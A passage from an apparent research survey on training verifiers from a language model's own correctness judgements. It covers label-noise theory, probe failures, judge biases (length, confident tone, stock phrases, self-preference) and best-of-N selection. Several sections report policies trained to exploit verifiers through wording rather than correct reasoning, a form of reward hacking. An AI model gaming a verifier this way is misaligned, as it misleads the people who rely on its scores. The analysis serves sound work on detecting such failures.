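v(x) − c(x) = [v(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − c(x)]

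More self-labels shrink the first part. They leave the second unchanged, because it depends on the judge and on what the verifier can use.

### How a verifier can improve on single verdicts

A verifier can still be more accurate than the individual labels it learned from, partly because it averages over prompts. Suppose five wordings of the yes/no question give a correct answer scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the five would produce the wrong hard label, but the average of 0.59 would produce the right one. A verifier trained on labels from randomly chosen wordings learns to compute this average in one pass.

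If each verdict has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of 5 verdicts is wrong 16% of the time, and the majority of 25 less than 2%. Averaging over similar answers also reduces independent errors. Neither kind of averaging reduces an error that recurs in every verdict.

Using a small verifier can also help, because it can't memorise every odd verdict. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, trained a small neural network on artificial data with randomly altered labels. The network was very poor at predicting new altered labels, but it classified new examples correctly until the label error rate became very high.

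A third source of improvement is context that the judge has and the verifier lacks. Kadavath and colleagues' model judged short answers better when it also saw other answers to the same question. A verifier trained on those scores would learn to predict a better-informed verdict from one answer alone. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related method called bootstrapped few-shot prompting. A model labels some examples, which are then included with their labels in the prompt for the next round of labelling. They didn't train a verifier on the results, so it is unclear how much of the benefit a verifier would keep. The labelled examples can also pass on the model's mistakes.

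### Two sets of labels with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, half are correct. Tidy answers, meaning those that are neatly laid out and confidently worded, make up 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones.

An erratic judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of answers. A tidiness judge outputs "yes" exactly when an answer is tidy, which gives the right verdict on 80% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Both judges are 70% accurate, and their hard labels have the same AUROC of 0.7.

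The table shows what a flexible verifier would learn from each judge with unlimited data, assuming that it can recognise both correctness and tidiness.

| Kind of answer | Number | Output after training on the erratic judge | Output after training on the tidiness judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and tidy | 400 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Correct and untidy | 100 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wrong and tidy | 200 | 0.3 | 1 |
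| Wrong and untidy | 300 | 0.3 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier trained on the erratic judge classifies every answer correctly, even though 30% of its training labels were wrong. The verifier trained on the tidiness judge stays at 70% accuracy however many labels it gets. It accepts 600 answers, of which 400 (67%) are correct.

Using this verifier is still better than accepting every answer, as long as tidy answers remain more likely to be correct. But if someone tidies every answer without changing its content, the verifier accepts all 1,000, and the correct share of accepted answers falls to 50%. The tidying does not affect the verifier trained on the erratic judge.

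A well-calibrated judge can still have this problem. Suppose the tidiness judge gave every tidy answer a score of 0.67 and every untidy one a score of 0.25, which are the actual shares of correct answers in the two groups. The judge would be perfectly calibrated until the rewriting, but it still couldn't distinguish a correct tidy answer from a wrong tidy one.

A real judge may combine some checking with a preference for tidiness. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts wrong ones that are tidy, and is 80% accurate. A small verifier that can recognise tidiness but not correctness would learn to output 1 for tidy answers and 0.25 for untidy ones, and would be only 70% accurate. It would still accept the tidy wrong answers, and because of its limited capacity it would also reject the untidy correct ones.

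### Which errors average out

Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels "label noise". *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) distinguishes two models of it. In class-conditional noise, the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so a few constants describe it completely. In instance-dependent (or feature-dependent) noise, the chance of an error varies with the example itself, so describing it requires a function of the whole input.

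For a judge, let a(x) be the chance of accepting a correct answer with features x, and b(x) the chance of accepting a wrong one. A formula from Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, then gives the share of "correct" labels:

m(x) = a(x)c(x) + b(x)(1 − c(x))

If a and b are constants, this becomes m(x) = b + (a − b)c(x). The verifier's outputs then rank answers by their chance of being correct whenever a is greater than b, though 0.5 may be the wrong threshold. If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, all outputs lie between 0.75 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 would accept every answer, but a threshold of 0.85 would accept only answers that are more likely right than wrong. Changing the threshold can therefore correct for a judge's general tendency to accept or reject answers.

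When a and b vary between kinds of answer, a must exceed b for every kind. The tidiness judge has a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 on average, but a and b are both 1 for tidy answers and both 0 for untidy ones. In both cases c(x) drops out of the formula, so the label gives no further information about correctness.

Menon and colleagues also studied errors that are equally likely for correct and wrong examples with the same x. If the error rate is below 50% for every x, the best classifier at a threshold of 0.5 is the same as with perfect labels. This result doesn't extend to other thresholds or to ranking. For example, suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being correct and the judge errs on such answers 40% of the time. Its expected label is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.58. Another answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and the judge makes no errors on answers like it, so its expected label is 0.70.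 Both are above 0.5, but best-of-N selection would pick the second answer, which is less likely to be correct.

Label errors leave the ranking of examples intact if they are concentrated on borderline cases and some further conditions hold. Menon and colleagues tested this with images of the handwritten digits 6 and 7, making label errors most likely for the hardest images. With about 30% of the training labels wrong, two methods still reached 94% and 96% accuracy. Such errors are plausible for human labellers, who mostly struggle with ambiguous examples. A language model that accepts well-written mistakes may instead mislabel answers that are clearly wrong to an expert.

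With two classes, a classifier can in theory tolerate random label errors until half of the labels are wrong. Oyen and colleagues found that errors far from the true boundary between classes can be much more harmful. In their experiments, the most harmful feature-dependent errors significantly reduced accuracy when only 10–20% of labels were wrong. The data were artificial and mostly two-dimensional, with 100 training examples per class, so the exact figures may not apply to language models.

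Earlier results on robustness to label noise are consistent with this. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports good accuracy on handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, even when some wrong labels were more common than others, but the correct label still had to be the most likely one by at least a small margin. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a robustness result for errors equally likely to produce any wrong label, and leaves class-conditional and instance-dependent noise to future work.

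Real labelling errors often don't follow the simpler models of label noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, cites a statistical test showing that the label errors in Clothing1M, a large set of clothing images, depended on the images themselves.

### What self-labels cannot reveal

A developer who knew a(x) and b(x) could rearrange the formula to recover the chance that an answer is correct:

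c(x) = (m(x) − b(x)) / (a(x) − b(x))

Self-labels provide an estimate of m(x), but many combinations of a, b and c produce the same m. If all tidy answers were correct and all untidy ones wrong, a perfect judge would produce the same labels as the tidiness judge. No analysis of the answers and their labels could distinguish the two situations without a further assumption about correctness. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) states more generally that the error rates of instance-dependent noise are unidentifiable without constraints.

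A better training algorithm can't remove this limit. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that in the worst case, any method that learns only from noisy labels has excess error proportional to the average noise rate. Ordinary training, which minimises the error on the noisy labels, already achieves the best possible guarantee. Doing better requires clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. A similar proof in *Label Noise* (2024) uses a data point whose noisy label is always the same whatever its true class, so seeing that point again provides no new information.

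Testing on held-out self-labels can even favour the worse verifier. The verifier trained on the tidiness judge would agree with that judge on 100% of new answers, while the one trained on the erratic judge would agree with its judge on only 70%, even though it would be right every time.

Asking the model the same question again can expose some random errors, because its verdict may change. But a consistent verdict could be either correct or a mistake the model makes every time. Telling which requires outside information, such as correctness labels or edits known to leave correctness unchanged.

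High confidence doesn't prove that a verifier has learned to judge correctness either. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. An ideal method would give the opinions intermediate scores and the maths solutions scores near the extremes. Every tested method that used no correctness labels for these tasks was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

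### Truth and other prominent features

One proposed way around the problem is to look for properties that only truth should have. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on a model's hidden states. Each question appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the two versions, the loss for one question is:

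(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rewards confident outputs. The hope was that few features other than truth would satisfy both requirements.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy both terms of the loss. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Setting p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, so the loss alone can't single out truth. The proof doesn't show which feature a probe will find in practice, because that depends on the model, the prompt and the training method.

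Farquhar and colleagues tested what several unsupervised probes learned when classifying film reviews as positive or negative from the hidden states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Two simple clustering methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead, and CCS did the same in many runs.

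In a more realistic version of the experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert and then gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

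Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to have many truth-like features, because representing the beliefs of many different people and groups helps it predict internet text. If it had only a few, as a defender of the approach could argue, researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge.

The CCS loss doesn't specify what to look for, whereas a yes/no judge's prompt is a question about correctness. Canavan and colleagues' experiments show that asking about correctness doesn't always solve the problem. Their prompting methods used the difference between a base model's log-probabilities for a positive and a negative reply, which ranks answers in the same order as the yes/no score. They also tested several kinds of probe.

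One experiment used a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. A note that a character agreed with the solution reduced the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another experiment, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness. The exception was a group of methods that combined many probes, but combining probes didn't reliably help elsewhere. The prompting methods in both experiments used Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, and newer or instruction-trained models might follow the question more closely.

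A model also can't apply a standard it has no reason to associate with the question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. On some standard benchmarks, training on these labels worked as well as training on known answers. But the labels were no better than guesses in a test where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun and the prompt didn't state this rule.

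### Errors shared across questions

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* attributes the harm from wrong labels to errors shared across questions, rather than to the error rate. It studies policies trained to match the majority answer among their own samples. Each training update combines the effects of many questions. On the models measured, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, but many can do a lot if they push the policy in the same direction.

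The main test measured the cosine between the direction of an update based on faulty labels and that of an update based on known answers. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite directions. The faulty labels came from reversing some of the correct labels, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect responses as right.

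| Share of labels reversed | Cosine, random errors | Cosine, length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The values slightly above 1 come from estimation error. When the length rule made 31% of the labels wrong, the update turned slightly away from the correct direction. Random errors did not change the update's direction.

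The paper's formula explains why larger batches help in one case but not the other. Let ε be the share of questions with wrong labels and B the number of questions in a batch. Let ρ_e be the average alignment between the errors on different questions, and ρ_g the average alignment between their correct updates. If errors and correct updates are about the same size for a single question, then:

R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

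R is the size of the part of the error perpendicular to the correct update, relative to the size of that update. With ε = 0.2 and ρ_g = 0.02, raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 reduces R from 0.18 to 0.05 if the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0). If ρ_e is also 0.02, the same increase reduces R only from 0.26 to 0.20, and no batch size can bring it below 0.20.

Majority voting made mostly unrelated errors. It gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the responses in the main test, and its cosine was 0.997. The wrong majority answers were specific to individual questions, so their effects largely cancelled out.

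The principle also applies to verifiers, because a verifier's training update adds up the effects of many labels on shared parameters. Randomly reversing a share ε of labels shrinks the expected policy update by a factor of 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. If a verifier can recognise correctness, the gap between its outputs for correct and wrong answers shrinks by the same factor. With 30% of labels reversed, the gap is 0.4, as in the example of the erratic judge.

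The favourable result for majority voting is harder to apply to a verifier trained on a model's own judgements. A judge applies the same prompt and learned preferences to every answer, so its errors are more likely to follow a common pattern. GRPO also cancels any constant added to all the scores for a question, whereas a verifier trained on hard labels can learn the judge's overall tendency to say yes or no. The measurements also cover single updates on new samples. A verifier that trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset may memorise individual errors that would otherwise cancel out.

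However, shared preferences don't always do much immediate damage. An existing reward model had a cosine of 0.982, measurably below 1 but far better than the length rule, even though its errors were clearly aligned across questions.

Even for policies, similar updates didn't produce equally good results. After 20 training steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with known answers. Doubling the number of questions per batch didn't close a similar gap on the hardest problems, so random error in each update probably wasn't the cause.

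## Surface features that judgement scores follow

Researchers have tested real judges and verifiers for biases like those of the hypothetical tidiness judge. The clearest test changes one surface feature of an answer, such as its length, without changing its correctness, and compares the scores before and after. Many studies instead measure how scores correlate with the feature across different answers, which is weaker evidence because those answers also differ in quality.

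Some studies tested prompted judges, while others tested trained verifiers or reward models that learned from human preferences to score overall quality. A verifier trained on a judge's labels may not share the judge's biases, so showing that a bias carries over requires measuring both. *Hard2Verify* (2026) tests 29 prompted critics and process reward models on solutions to recent, difficult maths questions. *VerifyBench* (2025) tests fine-tuned verifiers alongside prompted general models and reports that verifiers are highly sensitive to the structure of their input. Neither benchmark compares a judge with a verifier trained on its labels.

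### Length

Reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of about 0.27 to 0.37, where 1 would mean that scores always rose with length. Longer responses may also be more complete, so these correlations don't establish that the models reward length itself.

A reward model can learn a preference for length from human labels, even without a judge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that preferring the longer response reproduces 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, two collections of human votes on chatbot responses. Guessing would reproduce 50%, so the preference is real but small. Some of it is also justified, since two corrections for length more than doubled the reward models' failure rate on prompts where people favour the longer response.

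Earlier work also found a length bias in prompted judges, and *reWordBench* (2025) shows a simple way to control for it. Llama-3-70B compared responses chosen with two reward models. To check whether one set was winning only because its responses were longer, the researchers kept only the pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The same set still won 52% to 58% of the time, depending on the test, although each test had only 100 to 250 pairs.

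Other judges show little sign of a length bias. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between a judge's scores and answer length. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the models trained for the task but didn't score higher. For the same type of task, the correlation was positive for some models' answers and negative for others'. The answers weren't matched for quality, so a preference for length could have gone unnoticed if the longer answers were worse.

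In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) changed the length of solutions while holding correctness fixed. They had GPT-4o rewrite solutions from ProcessBench in several ways and, for edits meant to preserve meaning, check that the mathematical operations and results were the same. Two trained process reward models, each with 7 billion parameters, scored the solutions before and after rewriting. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

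| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Sentences reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unjustified assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
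| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Making solutions wordier lowered their scores slightly, and so did making them more concise, so neither verifier generally preferred longer or shorter solutions. These edits changed sentences within steps but not the number of steps, which can matter separately. It did for uPRM's judge, whose probabilities were multiplied together, which tended to count against long solutions.

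### Wording and tone

The first four rows of the table suggest that these verifiers give similar scores to different fluent wordings of a solution. GPT-4o's rewritten solutions were presumably as fluent as the originals, so the test doesn't show how a correct solution in clumsy or broken English would score.

A second experiment by Tiwari and colleagues found a much larger effect. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to earn high scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Skywork verifier. On new problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the average score was 0.246 for the original policy and 0.641 for the trained one. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing their mathematical content lowered the average to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was:

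(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites this result as evidence that process reward models favour surface form over logical validity. Rewording may have mattered so much more here because training had steered the policy towards phrases that this verifier scores highly. Ordinary solutions would contain fewer of these phrases.

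The 43% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from one policy and one verifier, and the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the original policy. If rewording lowered the scores of those solutions too, wording would account for less of the gain. The smaller verifier may also be more sensitive to wording than the 7-billion-parameter version in the table. The remaining 57% doesn't represent better reasoning, because the policy never solved more than about 4% of its training problems.

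Confident tone has a strong effect on some reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, each with a better response and one designed to exploit a known type of weakness. In one category, the worse response lacks hedges such as "probably". GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the better response higher in only 21% of these pairs, and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B did so in 40%. Averaged over all categories, the eight models' accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse in most categories than two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

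Removing a hedge can change what a sentence claims. The evidence may support "The drug probably helps" but not "The drug helps". The result therefore shows that some reward models penalise justified caution, which isn't quite the same as preferring the more confident of two equally correct answers. It may matter less for maths solutions, which contain few hedges. All eight models learned to score responses in general, so the test doesn't show how a prompted judge or a verifier trained only on correctness would respond.

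### Layout and stock phrases

Researchers often measure layout by counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. It also measures the share of a response's tokens that appear in the question. Language models often write in several paragraphs with key points in bold, so a reward model could learn to treat this layout as a sign of quality. As with length, a correlation between these counts and the scores would not show that layout itself affects the scores, since carefully written responses may also have a clearer layout.

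Researchers who changed minor details while holding correctness fixed found mostly small effects. Reordering the sentences within a step changed the scores of Tiwari and colleagues' trained verifiers by 0.03 or less. Extra punctuation had little effect on most methods in Canavan and colleagues' experiment. Neither experiment tested headings, bold text or boxed final answers, which make a solution look finished.

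Text that contributes nothing to a solution can have a larger effect. Gupta and Joshi report that such text, including stock phrases that often introduce reasoning, can make judges accept more wrong answers. The effect varies widely between judges, and larger models are not reliably less affected. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang and colleagues, 2026), which they cite, reports the same weakness in fine-tuned verifiers that write out a verdict. Verifiers that output a score directly were much more robust.

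This is one of the few surface effects that researchers have found in both prompted judges and trained verifiers. The fine-tuned verifiers may not have learned the weakness from a judge's labels, though, because they started out as language models and may have had it before any training as verifiers.

### Answers the judge wrote itself

A judge may score its own answers higher because it wrote them, a bias researchers call self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that the better language models were at recognising their own summaries of news articles, the more strongly they favoured them. Later studies reported self-preference in maths, code and general chat.

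Two less surprising explanations are possible. A strong model may correctly choose its own answers because they are better than the alternatives. Most later studies allow for this by looking only at questions where the judge's own answer is known to be worse. But these questions tend to be hard for the judge, so it may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't identify the right one.

To separate this second explanation from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared the judge's treatment of its own wrong answers with its treatment of other models' wrong answers. They began with a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer from another model. The judge compared the two, and they recorded the probability it gave to its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a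 third model that was also worse than the reference answer, and repeated the comparison. Self-preference is the difference:

P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

If a hard question merely confuses the judge, the two probabilities should be about equally high. The table shows some of the results, in percentages and percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Chooses its own worse answer | Difference from other models' worse answers | Number of questions |
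|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH-500 | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 4.9 | 2,261 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 | 873 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time and other models' wrong answers 34.1% of the time, so self-preference probably doesn't explain all of the 54.1%.

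Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have measured. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or favoured the other models' wrong answers over its own.

The reduction varied widely between judges. In the average, a judge with a negative difference counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that keep most of their self-preference. On MATH-500, for example, the average reduction was 98.8%, even though Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its original self-preference. Seven of the 11 judges showed statistically significant self-preference on MMLU. In the Qwen2.5 family, self-preference rose steadily with size, from 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3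 at 72 billion. The larger models made fewer mistakes, so their figures are based on fewer questions.

Two wrong answers to the same question may not be equally convincing. If the judge's own answer is more plausible, it would get more votes whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, and got similar but less certain results. For open-ended tasks such as translation, they used other language models to decide which response was better, so those models' errors could also affect the results.

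Asking judges to reason before choosing reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models. Judges were also about equally uncertain whether or not they were assessing their own answers, which supports the view that hard questions cause much of the apparent self-preference.

The remaining bias could come from the judge favouring a familiar style, without recognising the work as its own. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own, which is consistent with this explanation. They measured resemblance by converting each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, and averaging the cosine between two models' embeddings over all the problems. The pattern held for the 24 pairs of models within a family and for the 108 pairs from different families. But models that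 write alike may also make the same mistakes, and embeddings don't separate style from shared mistakes. An experiment on style would have to present the same wrong solution in several models' styles.

For a developer who trains a verifier on self-labels, how often a judge is wrong matters more than why. A judge that chooses wrong answers 40% of the time, regardless of who wrote them, has no self-preference but still produces many wrong labels. Replacing it with another judge that is often wrong on the same questions would not fix this. The judges in Roytburg and colleagues' study chose between two answers, and a judge that scores one answer at a time may behave differently.

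### Answers that are nearly right

A wrong solution can look almost entirely right when it differs from a correct one by a single sign or number. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 paper, reports that prompted models often fail to detect such local errors. It tested several model families on multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, and accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. Giving them explicit criteria improved their accuracy.

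A judge that misses small errors would produce this imbalance. If its score depends mainly on how closely a solution resembles a correct one, it will easily pass both correct and nearly correct solutions. The wrong solutions it rejects will mostly have obvious faults.

Two studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that some verifiers are more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one, while for others the reverse is true. Cai and colleagues found that a language model checking answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. El Mansouri and colleagues found that AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. They created the wrong answers by deliberately corrupting correct ones, so these may have been easier to detect than a model's natural mistakes.

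The lower half of Tiwari and colleagues' table shows how two trained verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork, score solutions that keep their style but no longer fit the question. When only the numbers in the question changed, both verifiers' scores fell substantially, so they do compare the solution with the question. When a step gained an unjustified assumption, Qwen's average score fell by 0.78 and Skywork's by only 0.15. With the Qwen verifier, many of the altered solutions lost their entire score, while others lost almost nothing.

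A verifier isn't always wrong to change its score only slightly when an assumption is added. In Tiwari and colleagues' example, the new sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then continues as before. If nothing later depends on the assumption, the final answer may still be correct, so a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer should lower its score little, if at all. Skywork's verifier estimates that chance, whereas Qwen's looks for the first wrong step, which may explain some of the gap between them.

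The results for solutions paired with a different question are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises such solutions and that Qwen largely fails to, but in their averages Qwen's score falls more. They conclude that process reward models work mainly as "fluency detectors". That description doesn't fit well with how much the scores changed when numbers were altered, because those solutions were just as fluent as before. It seems safer to conclude that each verifier detects some kinds of error and misses others.

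*Variation in Verification* (2025) studied judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict, using 12 benchmarks, 14 open models and GPT-4o. Like Song and colleagues, it reports that stronger generators' mistakes are harder to detect. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that one of these judges rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator became stronger. Strong generators mostly fail on harder questions, which are also harder for the judge, so this isn't a controlled test of resemblance. Whatever the cause, a judge that works well on one generator's answers may become much less useful when a developer switches to a better generator.

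On long tasks, an answer can be nearly right because it meets part of a requirement. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the mistakes three recent models made when checking research reports and programming work against lists of criteria. One common mistake was to treat partial evidence as proof that a criterion was fully met. Another was to add requirements that the criterion didn't contain, such as specific wording. On programming tasks, GPT-5.4 was usually too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps.

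A judge that relies on resemblance might also reject correct solutions that use an unusual method. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes a way to test this by keeping an equation fixed and giving the judge several valid derivations of the same result. A judge that checks the algebra should accept all of them. Tests that only add errors to correct solutions cannot reveal this problem.

### Output layers and likelihoods

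How a verifier calculates its score can also affect how much it depends on exact wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has a separate output layer. If h is the hidden state that the language model computes for a question and response, and u is a list of learned weights, then:

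explicit score = u · h

An implicit reward model has no added layer and uses DPO's score, which compares the response's probability under the trained and original models:

implicit score = β log(π(response) / π₀(response))

Implicit reward models often rank new responses less accurately than explicit reward models, even when both start from the same language model and train on the same pairs of responses with the same loss.

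Suppose a model can reply to a statement with "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The training data contain only one comparison, in which "Yes" is labelled better than "No". A good reward model should also score "Sure" above "Never", because "Sure" means roughly the same as "Yes" and "Never" roughly the same as "No".

For the implicit model, the score difference between "Yes" and "No" depends only on their logits. With β = 1, a training step of size η raises the "Yes" logit by η, lowers the "No" logit by η, and leaves the other two logits unchanged. Because the four probabilities must add to 1, all four log-probabilities also shift by the same small amount.

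| Reply | Change in logit | Change in implicit score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +η | +0.8η |
| No | −η | −1.2η |
| Sure | 0 | −0.2η |
| Never | 0 | −0.2η |

The scores of "Sure" and "Never" fall by the same amount, so the model does not learn which is better, however long training continues. It has learned to score one particular word above another, without learning to score agreement above disagreement in general.

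The explicit model's training step instead moves u in the direction of h(Yes) − h(No). The score of "Sure" rises relative to that of "Never" if the difference between their hidden states points in a similar direction, which it often does because hidden states tend to reflect meaning. Razin and colleagues proved both results for one-token responses, assuming that training doesn't change the hidden states.

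Razin and colleagues then tested longer responses without that assumption. They trained four small language models as both explicit and implicit reward models, using handwritten responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, with agreement always preferred. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

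An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so training had usually lowered the probability of the reworded agreement below that of the reworded disagreement. Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests this happens because raising the probability of one phrase lowers the probability of others that could appear in the same place, and these often have the same meaning.

The difference was smaller on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences about chatbot responses. The explicit version lost some accuracy on paraphrased and translated responses, but was usually still more accurate than the implicit version. When the subject changed to maths or code, the implicit version did as well or better. A separate output layer therefore makes a reward model less dependent on wording, but not better at judging unfamiliar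 subjects.

Another proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because raising the score of a correct response also makes the model more likely to write it. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit models identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models. They generated no valid routes themselves, so learning to check responses evidently didn't require learning to write them.

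A verifier that scores an answer by its probability of "Yes" relies on token probabilities, as implicit models do, but it uses the probability of the verdict rather than that of the answer's own words. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit models also hold for this kind of verifier. A developer who trains a verifier on yes/no self-labels can therefore avoid the implicit models' weakness by scoring answers with either an output layer or the probability of "Yes". Hosseini and colleagues' verifier ranks solutions by their likelihood, so it is an implicit model and may be more sensitive to paraphrasing.

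## Selecting and training against a self-labelled verifier

A verifier that ranks most answers correctly can still fail when a developer uses it to pick the top-scoring answer or trains a policy to earn high scores. Both uses favour the answers it scores highest, which can include wrong answers that were too rare to affect its test results.

Most studies of this problem use a judge's verdicts directly as the reward. Gadetsky and colleagues instead trained a separate verifier on self-labels first, but one of their three policies still exploited it. A verifier that closely reproduces its judge's labels will probably share the judge's weaknesses, though few experiments have tested this.

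### Picking the highest score

Suppose a generator gets half of its answers right. Another 49% are ordinary mistakes, which the verifier always scores below the correct answers. The last 1% are mistakes that it scores above everything else. The verifier's AUROC is 49/50, or 0.98. Best-of-N selection returns a correct answer if the N answers include at least one correct answer and none of the rare mistakes. This has probability 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

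| Number of answers (N) | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 25 | 78% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 400 | 2% |

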